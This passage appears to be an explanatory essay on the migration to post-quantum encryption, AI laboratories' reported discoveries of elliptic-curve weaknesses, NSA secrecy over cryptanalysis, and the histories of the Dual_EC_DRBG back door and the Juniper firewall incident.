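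New encryption protects only the messages people send after adopting it. Suppose a state has been copying a ministry's encrypted traffic since the start of 2020 and learns to decrypt it in 2032. The state can then read ten years of messages if the ministry replaced its encryption at the start of 2030, and still seven years if it did so at the start of 2027.

The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple rule. If messages have to stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption will take *y* years, the last message sent under the old encryption has to stay secret until *x* + *y* years from now. Some secrets are at risk if an adversary learns to decrypt them before then. If messages have to stay secret for 15 years and the replacement takes four, a breakthrough within the next 19 years would put some of them at risk.

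Copied messages give their holder something that even Ultra did not, because no later repair can take away access to them. They do lose value over time, but an agent's name may matter for decades, whereas a convoy's position is useless after a few days. The holder also has only the messages it copied when they were sent.

Forging signatures is much more like hacking. A forger has to send a fake update or a false proof of identity to the target's computer, which may keep a copy. Forgery also stops working once the target no longer accepts the old signatures. Replacing signatures had seemed less urgent than replacing key exchange, because a spy can't forge them until someone builds a quantum computer that can do it. Valsorda now considers both urgent, since he suspects an attack that works without a quantum computer.

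### How long the replacement will take

Replacing encryption is slow, as changing Enigma was. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gave American agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 to finish. In March, Google had already set a 2029 target.

The discoveries have made these dates look late. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Google and the Mozilla community also sped up their plans, according to Geo News. NIST, the American standards agency, promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards.

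Some equipment will take much longer to upgrade. Many devices use a digital signature to check that their firmware, the basic software built into them, is genuine. The NSA warned that this check may be difficult to update, and that some owners will have to replace the hardware. Soghoian, by contrast, worries that a rush to replace encryption everywhere could take down important systems because nobody has tested the changes.

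Much ordinary web traffic is already better protected. Since 2024, Google's Chrome browser has used post-quantum key exchange by default with websites that support it. Chrome combines it with an elliptic-curve key exchange, so a spy who recorded such a connection would have to defeat both methods to decrypt it.

But if the curve has failed, the lattice method is the only protection left, so Anthropic's published lattice research matters even though nobody can carry out the attack. Anthropic took the results as a reason to have less long-term confidence in the kind of lattices the standards use. Valsorda was more hopeful. He thought the research showed that the AI companies were examining the new standards and had found nothing better than a theoretical attack. The companies later said that the weaknesses they were keeping secret did not affect those standards. That supports his view, but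 it does not cover what a better model might find next year.

### A second laboratory

A hidden lead based on these weaknesses would therefore be hard to detect, and the weaknesses would be slow to repair. But the lead would be much less secure against rivals, because two American companies both found such weaknesses in what they called "recent months". They withheld the dates, so the gap between them could have been days or months. By comparison, GCHQ made each of its 1970s discoveries at least two years before outsiders did.

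"Separately found" leaves open whether the two companies found the same weakness. The companies wrote of several weaknesses, while Whitehouse spoke of one discovery. If they found the same one, neither was alone in knowing about it for long. If they found different ones, each may have been the only one to know about its own, but a third laboratory then had more than one weakness to discover.

A third laboratory could be Chinese. A source in Geo News said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If codebreaking ability keeps pace with general ability, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of that lead. A Chinese laboratory might not be working on the problem, might lack the computing power, or might already have solved it and told only its own government. The American officials VandeHei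 describes also feared that China would steal the work.

### Whether the NSA already knew

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suggests that the NSA knew of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves long before the AI companies did. In 2015 the agency published a list of approved methods for protecting information up to top secret that left out P-256. In December 2026 it recommended the methods on that list as a stopgap. On this theory, the agency quietly protected American secrets in 2015 and kept reading other people's until it became clear that AI models could find the attack too.

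If Wang is right, the NSA had a hidden lead of at least 11 years, which would be the best modern example of what the codebreaking analogy predicts. But the evidence is thin. An agency that has to protect secrets for decades would want a larger margin of safety whether or not it knew of an attack. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new also counts against the theory, although a British official might not know what the NSA had found, or might not be free to say. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can settle the question.

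The theory does show how a government could partly escape the conflict between attack and defence. None of the methods the NSA told operators to remove is approved for American national security systems. If the secret weakness is in one of those methods, the agency could have exploited it without endangering properly configured classified networks, much as the Allies attacked Enigma while relying on SIGABA. American banks, hospitals and the AI companies, which are now replacing their own encryption, would have had no such protection.

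### Keeping the next discovery secret

The companies gave up much of the possible advantage by reporting what they found, and the government gave up more by warning the public. Rival codebreakers could also learn from the warning roughly where to look. Valsorda published his inference about 256-bit curves the same day the NSA published its guidance.

The NSA may try to control future discoveries more tightly. According to Geo News, it is considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and would limit what commercial users can do with AI models in this field. It also wants to see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

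A first look would let the NSA decide whether to exploit a weakness before most people at risk had heard of it. Soghoian thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If that is right, other agencies might have no say in the NSA's decision.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian expects the rules to fail because foreign AI companies could continue the research, and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The government also tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s, and eventually failed. The new rules could also hurt the American companies' research, since they employ many foreign experts who might lose access to it.

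But the NSA could benefit from even a brief monopoly. An agency with years of recorded messages and an attack that needs little enough computation could read much of its archive within months. It would keep what it had read even if a rival found the same attack soon afterwards. In such a case, a short lead in codebreaking can be much more valuable than a short lead in finding software flaws.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

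An agency can also plant a weakness rather than find one, as the owners of Crypto AG did. The NSA's back door in Dual_EC_DRBG let anyone who knew its secret predict numbers such as *a* and *b* and work out the key from them. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG as part of a standard in 2006. Buchanan writes that the NSA had become the "sole editor" of its specification, and that the agency reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use it in some products.

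The generator uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, and keeps a secret number *s*. To produce a random number, it calculates *sQ* and outputs all but 16 bits of that point's first coordinate. It then calculates *sP* and uses that point's first coordinate as the next *s*.

Suppose someone knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. They see one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and get a short list of points that includes *sQ*. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *sP*, because *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ*. They then have the generator's next secret number and can predict all its later output. They can use one further output to identify which point on the list was *sQ*.

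Whoever chose the two points could easily have picked *d* first. Anyone else would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find it, even with the full specification in front of them. The back door therefore came close to the ideal of NOBUS, a weakness that nobody but its owner could use. (One of the curves in the standard was P-256. If someone can now find discrete logarithms on that curve, they can calculate *d* from the published points and use the back door too.)

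Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained in 2007 that such a *d* could exist. They could not show that anybody knew it, and NIST kept the method, Dual_EC_DRBG, in its standard. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after documents Edward Snowden leaked pointed to an NSA back door. Like Crypto AG, the back door survived years of well-founded public suspicion.

The episode also made cryptographers distrust P-256 and the other curves that NIST had published in 2000. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA had supplied the seeds, the unexplained numbers used to generate the curves. Someone who secretly knew of a rare type of weak curve could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

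Anthropic researchers found the source of the seeds in October 2026. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that they came from a standard random-number function started with the computer's clock time in 1997 and 1998. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, so a dishonest designer could have chosen among tens of millions of starting times. That is enough to find a one-in-a-million weakness but far too few to find a very rare one. The procedure also yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the difference.

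The discovery makes it less likely that the NSA planted a weakness in P-256, but it isn't evidence for or against a weakness shared by all curves of that size. If Valsorda's reading of the December guidance is right, the secret weakness is probably a shared one. He suspects it also affects Curve25519, which the academic cryptographer Daniel Bernstein designed without the NSA's seeds.

### Juniper's changed lock

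Many organisations relied on Juniper's firewalls for their virtual private networks. The 2008 change to the firewalls' code replaced the standard's *Q* with a different point. Anyone who had kept the matching *d* could read the traffic, but nobody has shown publicly that anyone did. Juniper said in 2013 that it had generated its own point and passed the output through a second random-number generator, which should have hidden the numbers an eavesdropper needed. But a programming mistake made the firewalls skip the second generator.

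When a firewall set up a private connection, it sent one random number openly and often drew a secret number from the same generator soon afterwards. An eavesdropper who knew *d* could use the first number to predict the second, work out the encryption key and read the traffic, without breaking into the firewall or sending it anything.

The intruder who altered the code again in 2012 inserted another point, presumably one whose *d* they knew. As customers installed the new version, anyone who held the old *d* lost the ability to read their traffic and the intruder gained it, so the customers were no safer. Their firewalls worked normally, and Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorised code until December 2015.

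An earlier holder would probably have noticed that its decryption no longer worked on the updated firewalls. But it could hardly have explained the problem to Juniper without drawing attention to its own back door, so it might have had to stay silent while someone else read the traffic of its own country's companies and agencies.

The intruder only had to change one published number in the code, without solving the discrete logarithm problem or stealing the old *d*. The mathematics protected the old key but did not stop someone who could edit the software from installing a new one. The owners of Crypto AG were safer in this respect because they controlled the company.

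Juniper's first repair put the 2008 point back. This shut out the intruder but would have restored access for anyone who held the earlier *d*. In January 2016 the company announced that it would remove Dual_EC_DRBG.
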